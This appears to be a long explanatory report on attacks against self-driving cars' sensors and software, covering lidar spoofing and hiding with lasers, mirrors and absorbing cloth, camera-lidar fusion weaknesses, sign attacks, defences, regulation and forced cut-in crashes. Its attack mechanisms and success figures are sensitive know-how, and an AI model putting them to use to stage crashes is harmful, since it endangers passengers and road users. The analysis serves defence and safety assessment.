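None of these researchers reports a real collision. The closest result is the sudden braking in the mirror tests, which is unlikely to hurt anyone at 8 km/h. Yahia and colleagues produced rear-end crashes only in CARLA, a driving simulator. They inserted phantom points into a simulated car's lidar data, the car braked from about 25 km/h to a stop in roughly a second, and the car behind hit it. Bouferroum and colleagues got the same result with a more exact simulation of the reflections and with Autoware driving the car.

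A crash of this sort depends on the driver behind as well as on the phantom. If that driver is also travelling at 25 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, she needs about 14 metres to stop, while the car in front stops in about 3.5. A gap of 11 metres would be just enough. A two-second gap, which is almost 14 metres at that speed, would prevent the crash.

The evidence for hiding attacks is less complete. Yahia and colleagues made a cone disappear from the point cloud and from Autoware's map of occupied space, but they tested only one small object at one short distance from a stationary car. At 45 mph, the taxi in the hidden-barrier example would cover its 54-metre stopping distance in 2.7 seconds, during which its lidar might make 27 scans, each from a different position. If the barrier appeared partway through, the taxi could still brake and hit it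 at a lower speed. The attacker would also need the cameras and radar to miss the barrier, or the software to ignore their data.

The passenger with the broken wrist could use these studies to argue that manufacturers had public warning of the weakness. To prove that the weakness caused this crash, she would need evidence from the taxi showing what each sensor recorded and how the software responded.

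## Do newer lidars, cameras and radar close the gap?

Manufacturers can answer the mirror and cloth experiments by pointing to the better protection in newer lidars and to the car's other sensors, and each answer is sometimes right. Newer lidars make it hard to create a phantom obstacle with a laser, but they are worse at stopping attacks that hide a real one. Cameras and radar can detect an obstacle that the lidar misses, but this helps only if the software acts on their data when it conflicts with the lidar's.

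### Lasers aimed at lidar

A basic lidar cannot distinguish its own echo from somebody else's laser pulse. If a pulse of the right wavelength arrives while the receiver is open, the lidar computes a distance from it. An attacker's pulse can be much stronger than a real echo, so the lidar may record a false point and lose the real one.

In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) hid obstacles from lidar by exploiting two ordinary settings. Many lidars keep only the strongest echo of each pulse. The lidar or the driving software then discards any point very close to the sensor, where measurements are unreliable and the car's own roof causes reflections. The researchers sent pulses that imitated strong echoes from inside that zone. The lidar kept these false echoes instead of the real ones, and the filter then removed them, so the obstacle left no points.

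Researchers tested the laser attack on a car driving at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone. At least 90% of the cone's lidar points disappeared 92.7% of the time. In a simulator, a car running the Apollo driving software at up to 32 km/h hit a pedestrian or a stopped vehicle even when the attack hid the obstacle for only 40% of the drive. The car had sped up when it should have slowed, and the obstacle reappeared too late to prevent the crash. The simulation assumed that the laser removed every point in the targeted area.

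The real lidar in these tests was a 2016 model that fires at predictable times, and most earlier research had used the same one. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, examined nine commercial lidars, six of them newer designs. On the 2016 model, they could place more than 6,000 false points in the shape of a car or a person. They could not draw a chosen shape on any of the other six lidars on which they measured false points.

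### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

Newer lidars have two features that make attacks harder. Manufacturers added both to stop lidars on nearby cars from interfering with each other, so any security benefit is a by-product.

The first defence is timing randomisation, which fires each pulse at a slightly unpredictable moment. An attacker has to know when the lidar fired to put a false point at a chosen distance, and an error of 100 nanoseconds moves the point by 15 metres. On the lidars that Sato and colleagues measured, the typical displacement ranged from 1.5 metres to 110 metres, which is usually enough to scatter a car-shaped cluster of false points into noise.

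The researchers then modelled how this affects detection software. Without randomisation, a false car fooled the PointPillars network at least 88% of the time, whichever dataset it was trained on. With randomisation, the average success rate fell to 30% for the version trained on KITTI and 10% for Apollo, but stayed at 90% for Lyft and 100% for nuScenes, because those last two versions report a car from as few as ten points. Training on the Lyft and nuScenes datasets had protected PointPillars against Shadow Hack, the attack with an empty patch of road, but left it vulnerable to false cars even with randomisation.

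The second feature is pulse fingerprinting. The lidar sends its pulses in pairs, varies the gap between the two, and accepts only echoes with the expected gap. An attacker who sends many pulses will occasionally match the gap by chance. The one lidar tested that had fingerprinting accepted about 113 false points, compared with more than 6,500 for the 2016 model.

A hundred points can still be enough to create a phantom object. In the researchers' model, fingerprinting that limited attackers to that many points cut the success of phantom attacks by only 3% on average. It cut the success of hiding attacks by 63%, because a nearby car still has plenty of points for the software to detect after a hundred are removed.

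Timing randomisation is weaker against attacks that hide objects, because the attacker doesn't need to place false points accurately. Sato and colleagues flooded the lidar with pulses so that nearly every measurement picked up a false one, which scattered the real points to random distances. In an outdoor test, Apollo failed to detect five vehicles in front of the lidar for more than ten seconds. The method worked on most of the newer lidars. One lost only 28 points because the researchers had no laser at its wavelength, so that result is weak evidence of how well it is protected.

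Unpredictable firing times and paired pulses don't protect a lidar against a mirror, which returns the lidar's own pulses. The lidar times each echo from the moment it actually fired, so varying the firing time makes no difference, and paired pulses return with the correct gap between them. These features also can't detect cloth that absorbs the pulse, because it returns no signal to check.

A more elaborate fingerprint would have the same limit. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype lidar chip intended to vary the relative strength of its two pulses as well as the gap between them. Under a flooding attack, it kept 73% of the measurements of a scene with a pedestrian 40 metres away, compared with none without the extra check. The test took place indoors, and the researchers applied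 the check afterwards to recorded data from two separate scans. They acknowledge that other defences would be needed against an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses. A mirror is a simple example of such a relay, because both pulses travel the same path and lose the same share of their energy, so their relative strength stays the same.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

In 2025, some of the same researchers largely answered another objection a manufacturer could raise, that nobody had done any of this to a car at normal speed. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tracked an approaching car from up to 110 metres away and kept a laser on its roof lidar while a person drove it at up to 60 km/h. The test took place on a private road, with a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane.

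They tested two newer lidars, one of them with fingerprinting, and used a different detection program for each. They developed a stronger attack for the fingerprinted lidar that uses some knowledge of when the lidar scans. The table shows how often the software missed the pedestrian. The attack figures come from the runs at 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprinting: normal | No fingerprinting: attacked | Fingerprinting: normal | Fingerprinting: attacked |
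|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

Sato and colleagues stress that the attack on the lidar without fingerprinting lasted until the car was 20 metres away, which they give as the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. With the one-second delay and moderate braking assumed for the taxi in the hidden-barrier example, a car at that speed needs about 40 metres to stop. If it first detected the pedestrian at 20 metres, it would still be travelling at about 55 km/h when it reached him.

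The fingerprinting result depends on distance. At 20 to 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without an attack, so the laser made no measurable difference. The attack caused more misses farther out, where the software would otherwise have detected him reliably. The high miss rate without an attack also suggests that the detection software was poorly suited to this lidar. A carmaker's own software might do better both with and without an attack.

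A person was driving in these runs, so they don't show how self-driving software would have responded. The researchers tested that on a small vehicle running Autoware, with an older lidar. It stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car without the attack, but drove into the car at no more than 5 km/h when attacked. In a separate run at 15 km/h, it stopped for a nonexistent wall. The paper describes only lidar-based obstacle detection on this vehicle, so the crash is weak evidence for the paper's further claim that sensor fusion is far from a sufficient defence.

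Before publishing, Sato and colleagues reported the weakness to companies developing Level 3 and Level 4 cars with lidar. They note that a company such as Waymo may have its own countermeasures. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the protections in existing lidars as too weak to prevent a car from failing to detect pedestrians, and proposes recovering the scene from the raw signal instead.

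### What should the software do when its sensors disagree?

Suppose the lidar reports a clear road and the camera reports a barrier. The software can follow either of the two rules that came up with Shadow Hack, accepting an obstacle when one sensor reports it or only when both do. If the lidar misses a share m₁ of obstacles and the camera misses a share m₂, and their errors are independent, the share that the combined system misses is:

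either sensor is enough: m₁ × m₂

both must agree: 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

False obstacles follow the opposite pattern. Suppose the lidar misses 2% of obstacles, the camera misses 5%, and each reports a false obstacle 1% of the time.

| | Either sensor is enough | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles missed, no attack | 0.1% | 6.9% |
| Real obstacles missed, lidar blinded | 5% | 100% |
| False obstacles, no attack | 2% | 0.01% |
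| False obstacles, phantom in the lidar data | 100% | 1% |

A developer whose taxis draw complaints for braking for nothing has a reason to require more agreement between sensors before the car brakes, which makes it easier to hide an object from the car. Most commercial systems are surely more elaborate than a simple agreement rule, but their developers must still decide how much weight to give one sensor's reading when another's conflicts with it.

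Cao and colleagues tested three kinds of fusion software against their 2022 hiding attack. They took KITTI recordings of 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles, digitally deleted the lidar points that the laser would have removed, and left the camera images unchanged.

| Fusion software | Pedestrians detected: normal | Pedestrians detected: attacked | Vehicles detected: normal | Vehicles detected: attacked |
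|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | 73% | 4% | 72% | 6% |
| AVOD | 80% | 3% | 82% | 8% |
| Autoware | 63% | 0% | 44% | 0% |

Autoware's camera-lidar fusion confirmed an obstacle only if the lidar and camera detections overlapped by at least half. Without a lidar detection, it could not confirm a pedestrian even when the camera had an unobstructed view. Frustum-ConvNet first finds a candidate object in the camera image, then uses lidar points in that direction to locate it. Without those points, it could seldom locate the object accurately.

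Frustum-ConvNet's failure was less complete than it appears in the table, because the test counted a detection only if the computed box closely matched the object's true position. It still detected 29% of the vehicles when results were averaged over a range of looser and stricter standards. A car that slowed down for "something ahead, distance uncertain" might avoid some of these crashes, but it would also slow down for many shadows and posters.

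Zhang and colleagues make the same dependence explicit in their survey. They trace the steps from a laser attack to a collision, and one condition is that lidar dominates the sensor fusion.

An attacker can also make the sensors agree on something false. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the frustum attack, in which the attacker adds false lidar points in the same direction as a real car but at a different distance. The camera image shows a car in that direction, so it appears to confirm the false points. The attack succeeded against six designs, some with lidar alone and others with camera-lidar fusion. The attacker must place the lidar points accurately, which Sato and colleagues managed only on the 2016 model, so timing randomisation should make the attack much harder on a newer car.

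Extra sensors can also give an attacker another target. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) reports attacking camera-lidar fusion models by altering only the camera images. When a neural network combines camera and lidar data at an early stage, a misleading image can make its output wrong even though the lidar data are correct.

### One object, several sensors

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to defeat two sensors with a single object, whereas the usual case for fusion assumes that an attacker will defeat one at a time. They changed the object's shape because shape affects both the camera image and the lidar point cloud, while paint barely affects lidar. Starting with an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, they adjusted its surface much as in the 2019 attack on Apollo, until the fusion software in Apollo and Autoware overlooked it. The altered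 cone looked slightly battered.

In tests based on KITTI recordings, the altered objects went undetected more than 91% of the time. A real car-mounted lidar missed a printed version in 107 of 108 frames. The researchers tested camera and lidar together only in miniature, and both missed the object at 17 to 18 of 20 positions. In a simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

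These results came from attackers who had complete knowledge of the fusion software. An object designed for one fusion program fooled another about 75% of the time, but the researchers could study the code of all these programs. They also left out radar. They argue, but did not test, that a separate radar-based emergency braking system might not prevent the crash, since such systems often fail to stop in time and a sudden stop risks a collision from behind.

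In tests by a University at Buffalo team, two specially shaped objects placed on a car hid it from another vehicle's radar, as Kaiser (2024) reports for the university in *UB researchers find vulnerabilities in safety of AI in driverless cars*. The attack assumed full knowledge of the victim's radar software, and the researchers think it possible but unlikely that a member of the public could obtain this. They also say their work does not mean existing self-driving cars are unsafe.

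In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the same group, Zhu, Miao and colleagues, then used two small objects to keep a car continuously hidden from a test vehicle equipped with lidar, camera and radar. This is the most direct challenge to the manufacturer's reply, because the attack took place on a real vehicle and left no sensor to correct the others. But the test vehicle was the researchers' own, and they hid a car, whereas the attacker in the hidden-barrier example has to hide a long piece of concrete. His plain absorbing cover isn't designed to affect the taxi's radar or cameras, so he would have to rely on darkness, radar's coarse resolution and software that lets the lidar data override the other sensors.

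### Cars that rely on cameras

Tesla's current cars drive without lidar, so attacks on lidar don't affect them. Their cameras might easily detect a cover that absorbs infrared. If the cover is also matt black and the road is unlit, the cameras may miss it too, and the car has no lidar as a backup.

In the best-known attack on a Tesla, in 2019, researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, put a few small stickers on the road, and Autopilot treated them as a lane line and steered towards the oncoming lane. Teslas of that period also had a forward radar, but a second sensor helps only with things it can measure, and radar can't detect paint. Tesla replied that a driver can override Autopilot at any moment and should always be ready to. That is a fair point for a Level 2 system, but it wouldn't apply to a car with no one in the driver's seat.

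More recent work aims at sustained control of the victim's car. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), an attacker's car drives ahead of a camera-guided car and displays changing patterns that lead it to a destination the attacker has chosen. Both cars obey traffic lights and stop signs along the way, so an onlooker may notice nothing wrong. The researchers carried out the attack in simulation and on a physical test platform.

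### Do the attacks work on cars people can buy?

Nearly all of this research used to rely on open-source driving stacks, public datasets or simulators, and much of it still does. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) simulated eight attacks on cameras and three on radar using the nuScenes recordings. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested driving software from a public simulator competition. The paper's authors knew of no deployed vehicle that runs any of this software.

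There is some evidence from production cars, and it concerns traffic signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently misled the sign reader of a commercial system in real driving. This showed that an attack developed without access to a carmaker's software could work on it, but not how often such an attack would work.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four production models, each from one of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. They applied published methods for making a sign undetectable to stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, and tried 30 combinations of method, sign and car. Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 had no effect, so the overall success rate was under 7%. The original papers had reported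 an average of about 52% on academic software.

A likely reason is that the cars remember signs. Once the system has detected one, it stores the sign's type and location until the car has passed it, however long that takes. To hide the sign, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. To fake one, a single success will do. If each attempt works with probability p, and the car has n independent chances to detect the sign, then:

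chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack has an 80% chance of working on each of ten independent attempts, hiding an object succeeds only about 11% of the time because it must work on every attempt. Faking an object is almost certain to succeed because it needs to work only once. Wang and colleagues recalculated published results to account for the software's memory of earlier detections. Some hiding attacks with reported success rates of 50 to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the software.

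The same arithmetic applies to the hidden barrier if the taxi stores detected obstacles in a similar way. Its lidar might make 27 scans over the taxi's stopping distance. If the scans were independent, a cover that defeated 90% of them would get through all 27 about 6% of the time, and one that defeated 99% would get through about 76% of the time. But successive scans are far from independent. A cover that works from one position will probably work from a metre closer, which favours the attacker. Memory also doesn't help against a cover that works from the start, because the car has never detected the barrier and so has nothing stored.

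The sign tests therefore weaken the case against manufacturers but don't settle it. They covered cameras in driver-assistance systems, and hiding a printed sign from a neural network differs from preventing a lidar from receiving its echo. Attacks on the sensor probably carry over to commercial vehicles better than attacks tuned to a particular network, because sensor attacks take effect before any detection software runs. Sato and colleagues used lidars that anyone can buy, but they did not test them with the software that a driverless-taxi company uses.

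Averages across car models also matter less for a taxi fleet, because thousands of taxis may share the same sensors and software. The two combinations that worked on production cars worked reliably, so an attacker who found a method that worked on one taxi could expect it to work on the rest until the company changed the sensors or software. Finding a method would be harder than with a private car, because the attacker can't buy a Waymo taxi to practise on.

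## Which defences work, and what do safety rules require of manufacturers?

Researchers have made more progress against phantoms than against hidden obstacles. Software can test whether the points that make up a phantom are physically plausible before the car brakes, but a hidden obstacle produces few points or none, so the software has to infer its presence from something else. Safety rules mostly leave the choice of defence to the manufacturer, and it is unclear whether a mirror or a cloth at the roadside counts as a security problem under them.

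### Deleting what appears behind a mirror

In November 2026, Bouferroum and colleagues presented MirrorGuard, a defence against mirrors that make a car brake for nothing. It is a program that filters each lidar scan before the rest of the driving stack uses it, and it needs no new hardware. It works in four steps:

1. It looks for possible mirrors. It sets the road surface aside, groups the remaining points into clusters and picks out large, flat, upright surfaces between 2 and 18 metres away.
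2. It flags points that seem to lie behind one of these surfaces. A mirror is opaque, so the lidar cannot have received a direct echo from anything behind it.
3. It checks whether the flagged points are unusually dim and whether they persist, normally over at least four scans.
4. It deletes the confirmed points, along with neighbouring points that match them.

The second step is simple geometry. If the lidar is at the origin, the beam towards a point p crosses the plane of the surface at λp, where

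λ = (m · n) ÷ (p · n)

Here m is the centre of the surface and n is the direction perpendicular to it. If λ is between 0 and 1, the plane lies between the lidar and the point. The crossing must also fall within the edges of the surface, or the beam would have passed beside it.

The third step relies on the pulse bouncing off the mirror twice. If the mirror reflects a share ρ of the light, the echo keeps only ρ² of its strength. In real recordings, the phantom car was about 14% to 17% as bright as other things at the same distance. Most of this dimming probably comes from the reflected car itself or the angle of view, since the double bounce would dim an echo that much only if the mirror reflected about 40% of the light, and a good glass mirror reflects far more. An attacker might therefore do better by reflecting something brighter. When Bouferroum and colleagues doubled the phantom's brightness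 in the data, MirrorGuard deleted 89% of the phantom's points in the real recordings and 82% in simulation.

Without that change, it deleted 96.31% of the phantom's points in nine recordings from the original mirror experiments. Of the points it deleted, 98.30% were reflections. It wrongly deleted 483 of 22.9 million other points. Processing each scan took an average of 59 milliseconds on a server processor, less than the 100 milliseconds between lidar scans.

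The researchers also tested MirrorGuard in the CARLA simulator, with Autoware driving the car. The car stopped for the phantom in all 20 drives without MirrorGuard and in none of the 20 with it. When they added a second car behind the first, the second car hit the first in all five drives without MirrorGuard and in none of the five with it.

Older defences did badly on the same phantoms. Two programs that look for signs of laser attacks missed all 191, because a mirror returns genuine pulses along a real path. Neural networks trained on labelled examples of the mirror attack did better, but the share of phantom points found by the best one fell from 98% to 50% when the mirror stood at an angle outside the range in its training data.

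Evidence on false alarms is limited. MirrorGuard deleted nothing at object height on the car's path in two public recordings of city driving, but these contain only 459 scans, or about 46 seconds at ten scans a second. A taxi fleet would need results from far more driving, particularly past glass-fronted buildings and on wet streets. Bouferroum and colleagues say these two settings still need a dedicated test.

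MirrorGuard also holds back points in the direction of a suspected mirror until it has checked them, so they reach the driving software 0.73 seconds after the scan instead of 0.13. About 95% of a typical scan passes without this delay. But if a pedestrian stood in a suspect direction, the data showing them would arrive 0.6 seconds late, and a car at 45 mph would travel another 12 metres in that time.

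A fast car may pass the mirror before MirrorGuard has collected enough scans. At 35 km/h (22 mph), MirrorGuard missed the phantom in two of ten simulated drives, though both phantoms were so brief that Autoware's tracking software barely registered them. MirrorGuard does not cover any hiding attacks, curved mirrors, bad weather or moving mirrors, such as the motorised one in MirrorDrift.

### Counting the points in a box

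BBValidator is a much simpler defence, which Kobayashi and colleagues designed against Shadow Hack, the reflective sheet on the road that some software reports as a car. The software reports each object as a box, and the false car's box is almost empty. BBValidator raises the floor of each box slightly to exclude points on the road, then counts the points left inside. If there are too few, it discards the box.

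Kobayashi and colleagues tested BBValidator on 111 frames in which the attack had succeeded. With the floor raised by 5 centimetres and a minimum of eight points, it removed every false car. With the floor left where it was, removing them all required a minimum of 19 points, because points from the road inflated the count. Ordinary detection accuracy hardly changed. The standard score for cars in the KITTI recordings was 77.29 without BBValidator, and no setting changed it by more than about 0.01.

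BBValidator needs no hardware and only has to count points, so false alarms and delay are minor concerns. However, it can discard a real car. In a simulation with real vehicles, raising the minimum number of points sometimes made the lidar software lose a vehicle, although the camera software still detected it. A distant or very dark car may return only a handful of points, and so may an obstacle under an absorbing cloth. If the cloth lets a few echoes through and the detection software reports something there, BBValidator may discard the report. A manufacturer that adopts it to stop phantom braking could therefore make hiding attacks easier.

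### Checking against another sensor or another car

A thermal camera detects the heat that objects give off, so a mirror that fools lidar can't put a false car in its image. Yahia and colleagues fitted a thermal camera to their test vehicle. Where the lidar registered a phantom car, the thermal image showed only road at its usual temperature. In the test of hiding an object from the lidar, the mirror stood out as a cool rectangle against warmer asphalt.

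The thermal camera adds cost and needs calibration and a clean lens. It has low resolution, so it may miss a small or distant mirror, and on a hot day there may be little contrast between an object and its surroundings. Software also can't safely dismiss a lidar object just because it has no heat signature, since a concrete barrier or a car that has been parked all night can be as cold as the road.

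Yahia and colleagues also propose, but did not build, a program that looks for conflicts between the sensors a car already has. If the camera detected an obstacle where the lidar showed clear road, the program would give less weight to the suspect reading or slow the car until later data resolved the conflict. But sensors often disagree for harmless reasons. For example, a camera misses things in the dark that lidar detects, so a crude check might dismiss a real pedestrian as a phantom. Slowing down is safer than trusting the wrong sensor, but the car would have to do it often.

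Another car's sensors could help because they scan the scene from a different position. A mirror phantom moves when the observer moves, and a surface that deflects one car's pulses away may reflect another car's pulses back to it. In the hidden-barrier example, a taxi from the same fleet driving past earlier in the evening would have recorded the concrete barrier before the attacker covered it. If it had shared that record, the next taxi could have treated the missing barrier as a reason to slow down.

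Sharing data this way requires a reliable radio link, and the cars must agree precisely on where each one was. The data also goes out of date. After road crews move a barrier, a taxi using an old record would brake for something no longer there. If cars accepted reports from outside their own fleet, an attacker could send false ones, giving them a new way to create a phantom.

### Can any defence find a hidden obstacle?

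Curran and colleagues describe how some defences against laser attacks look for the shadow that a hidden object leaves in the point cloud. They add that an attacker may be able to cover the shadow with false points. An absorbing cloth also leaves a gap, so the same search might work on the covered barrier if the software could tell that gap from harmless ones.

It wouldn't work on the mirror that hid a traffic cone in Yahia and colleagues' tests, because reflected points filled the gap with false road surface. MirrorGuard's first step sets road points aside, so its second step would ignore the false road, even though it appears behind an opaque surface. Even a version that kept road points and deleted the false ones would leave an empty space where the cone stood, and the car would still have to decide how to respond to it.

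The thermal camera is the closest to a demonstrated defence, since it revealed the mirror. But the researchers tested it in only one setup, in clear, dry weather, and did not connect it to the car's driving software. Yahia and colleagues also suggest training a network to recognise mirror-like surfaces from the strength and shape of each lidar echo, but no suitable set of labelled data exists yet. More broadly, Curran and colleagues say that researchers often evaluate defences only briefly, can rarely prove them secure, and measure success in such different ways that their results are hard to compare.

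### What would it cost to slow down?

A car can protect itself against an obstacle it hasn't detected by driving slowly enough to stop once it does. Suppose, as before, that the car begins to brake one second after the first echo and slows at 6 metres per second squared. If that echo comes from d metres away, the highest speed from which it can stop in time, in metres per second, is:

v = √(36 + 12d) − 6

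The next table applies this to the lidar and the fog from the earlier range calculations.

| Surface facing the car | Highest safe speed, clear night | Highest safe speed, fog |
|---|---|---|
| 10% reflective | 97 mph | 59 mph |
| 1% reflective | 50 mph | 38 mph |
| 0.1% reflective | 24 mph | 21 mph |

A taxi travelling at 45 mph in the fog would have to slow to 38 mph to be safe from a 1% cover, which would make that stretch take about a sixth longer. Slowing enough to be safe from a 0.1% cover would nearly double the journey time even in clear air, and few passengers would accept that to guard against an attack they will almost certainly never meet. A modest reduction in speed doesn't protect against a mirror, which may keep the obstacle hidden until the car is very close.

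The car could instead slow only when it finds an unexplained gap. If it brakes gently from 45 mph to 20 mph, at 2 metres per second squared, holds that speed for 30 metres and accelerates again at the same rate, it loses about five seconds. With one harmless gap per kilometre, the trip would take 10% longer. The bigger problem is probably the risk of being hit from behind, because other drivers would see no reason for the taxi to slow down on a clear road. An attacker could also make the car slow down on an empty road by laying out the same cloth he would otherwise have used to hide an obstacle.

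### Is a roadside mirror a cyberattack?

UN Regulation 155 sets cybersecurity requirements in places that approve vehicles under UN rules, including the European Union and Japan, but not in the United States. A carmaker must show an approval authority that it has a system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, and that it has applied the system to the model it wants to sell. It must also keep monitoring for new attacks after the cars are sold.

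Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. Its list of threats includes interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, which fits a laser fired into a lidar. A mirror or a cloth fits poorly, because it sends no signal and leaves every component working normally. On a plain reading, the regulation probably doesn't cover these passive attacks, though an approval authority could interpret "interference" more broadly.

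That may become clearer through the work of the UN's working group on vehicle cybersecurity. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, the group will continue until November 2029, and its tasks include supporting the use of the cybersecurity provisions alongside the new UN rules on automated driving.

Under the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434, engineers list what an attacker could damage, trace how the attack might happen, rate how severe the harm would be and how feasible the attack is, and decide whether to remove, reduce, share or accept the risk. The feasibility rating depends partly on the time, expertise and equipment the attacker would need. An attack using a $60 set of mirrors would rate as highly feasible if a company included it in the analysis. But the standard is about protecting the vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, so a company could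 decide that a mirror on the pavement is outside the analysis.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a sensor or program works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. Manufacturers who follow it must look for the conditions that trigger such failures. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while using a system that needs supervision. It excludes cybersecurity threats.

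A stranger who sets up a mirror isn't using the car, so he isn't misusing it either. But a large reflective surface beside the road is the kind of triggering condition that manufacturers are supposed to look for under ISO 21448, and a glass shopfront can deflect a laser pulse in the same way without an attacker. Manufacturers also have to consider very dark obstacles, whether or not someone darkened them on purpose. The passive attacks are therefore probably neither cyberattacks nor foreseeable misuse in the standards' sense, but the physical conditions they create belong in an ordinary safety analysis.

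A company could still overlook physical attacks on sensors if its security team concentrated on hackers and its safety team considered only accidental conditions. The two ISO standards are not law in themselves, and they require a documented process rather than resistance to a particular mirror or cloth. An injured passenger's lawyer could compare that process with published attacks and available defences, such as MirrorGuard, to argue that the design was defective.

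### The UN's rules for automated driving

On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules require manufacturers to run an audited safety management system, show that the car poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report on its performance after sale. The car must also record safety-relevant data and drive at least as well as a competent human.

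The central document is the safety case, which the law firm Sidley describes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters relied more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. An assessor could therefore ask how a manufacturer has dealt with mirrors and absorbing covers, but a manufacturer that never raised the subject might not fail any set test.

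The comparison with a competent human would matter in the hidden-barrier example. If the cover was plainly visible in the headlights, a careful driver would have avoided the barrier, so the taxi fell short of that standard. If the cover was matt black and the road was unlit, a human might have hit the barrier too.

The same requirements exist in two legal forms. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's approvals. The other version falls under a 1998 agreement that leaves each country to put the rules into its own law. The United States, Canada and China are party only to the 1998 agreement. AFP's report in The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, quotes a UN official who expected the rules to take effect in January 2027. WAM had reported that they would take effect within about a month of the vote, but the official's date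 is more specific and probably more reliable.

### The United States still has no performance standard

Federal rules do not yet set a standard for how well an automated driving system must drive. On July 30, 2026, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with an SAE research body to gather data for the first such standard, as the law firm Hunton explains in *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would rely on guidance and strong enforcement "while we create performance requirements", according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026).

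Meanwhile, NHTSA has been making deployment easier. It has allowed Zoox to put up to 2,500 taxis a year into commercial service for two years without meeting parts of eight federal standards. Those standards were written for cars with a human driver and cover things such as windscreen wipers, mirrors, brakes and crash protection. As a condition of this permission, NHTSA can issue operating authorisations and revise them as Zoox's technology develops, which could let it ask about sensor weaknesses before a fleet expands. In June, NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for assessing automated vehicles.

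Pressure for stricter oversight is also growing. On July 8, NHTSA warned developers about driverless cars that had driven into emergency scenes or failed to respond to smoke, flares and traffic cones. Two weeks later, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress to require safety management systems. He also asked for a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws.

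Two of NHTSA's detailed proposals this year concern equipment. In October, the agency proposed new lighting rules, including standards for optional cyan lamps that show a car is driving itself, according to The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the agency's June proposal would keep existing stopping-distance limits but, for a car with no pedals, measure the distance from the moment the driving system sends the braking command. Because that measurement excludes the time taken to detect an obstacle, a taxi that detected a covered barrier far too late could still pass the test.

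## Can another driver force a crash by the way they drive?

An attacker can use a car to force a crash, without mirrors, cloth or lasers. They can cut in front of a self-driving car and brake so that it hits them, or make it brake so sharply that another driver hits it from behind. The self-driving car's quick reactions protect it well against hitting the car in front but do little to prevent a collision from behind.

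### How much room does a braking car need?

Suppose two cars are travelling in the same lane at 20 metres per second (45 mph) and the one in front brakes as hard as it can. If both can brake equally hard, they need the same distance to stop once their brakes are on. The follower therefore loses only the ground it covers before it starts to brake:

gap used up = speed × reaction time

At 20 metres per second, a self-driving car that reacts in 0.3 seconds travels 6 metres before it starts braking, and a human driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds travels 30. If an attacker cuts in 10 metres ahead at the same speed and brakes at once, the self-driving car stops with 4 metres to spare, but the human driver hits the attacker's car.

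A slower reaction also makes the impact harder, because the difference in speed grows while the car in front is braking and the follower is not. If both cars brake at 6 metres per second squared, the person hits the attacker's car while travelling 9 metres per second (20 mph) faster than it. If the attacker had cut in only 5 metres ahead, the machine would also have hit the attacker's car, but with a speed difference of 1.8 metres per second (4 mph).

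An attacker can do better by braking harder than the victim can, or by cutting in at a lower speed. The general formula is:

gap needed = vt + v² ÷ 2a − u² ÷ 2b

Here v is the follower's speed, t is its reaction time and a is its braking rate, while u and b are the speed and braking rate of the car in front. If the attacker cuts in at 15 metres per second (34 mph) instead of 20 and both cars brake equally hard, the self-driving car needs a gap of about 21 metres. It would need nearly 15 metres even if it reacted instantly. The assumed reaction time of 0.3 seconds may be too short, since software can take several frames to establish that a car is changing lanes.

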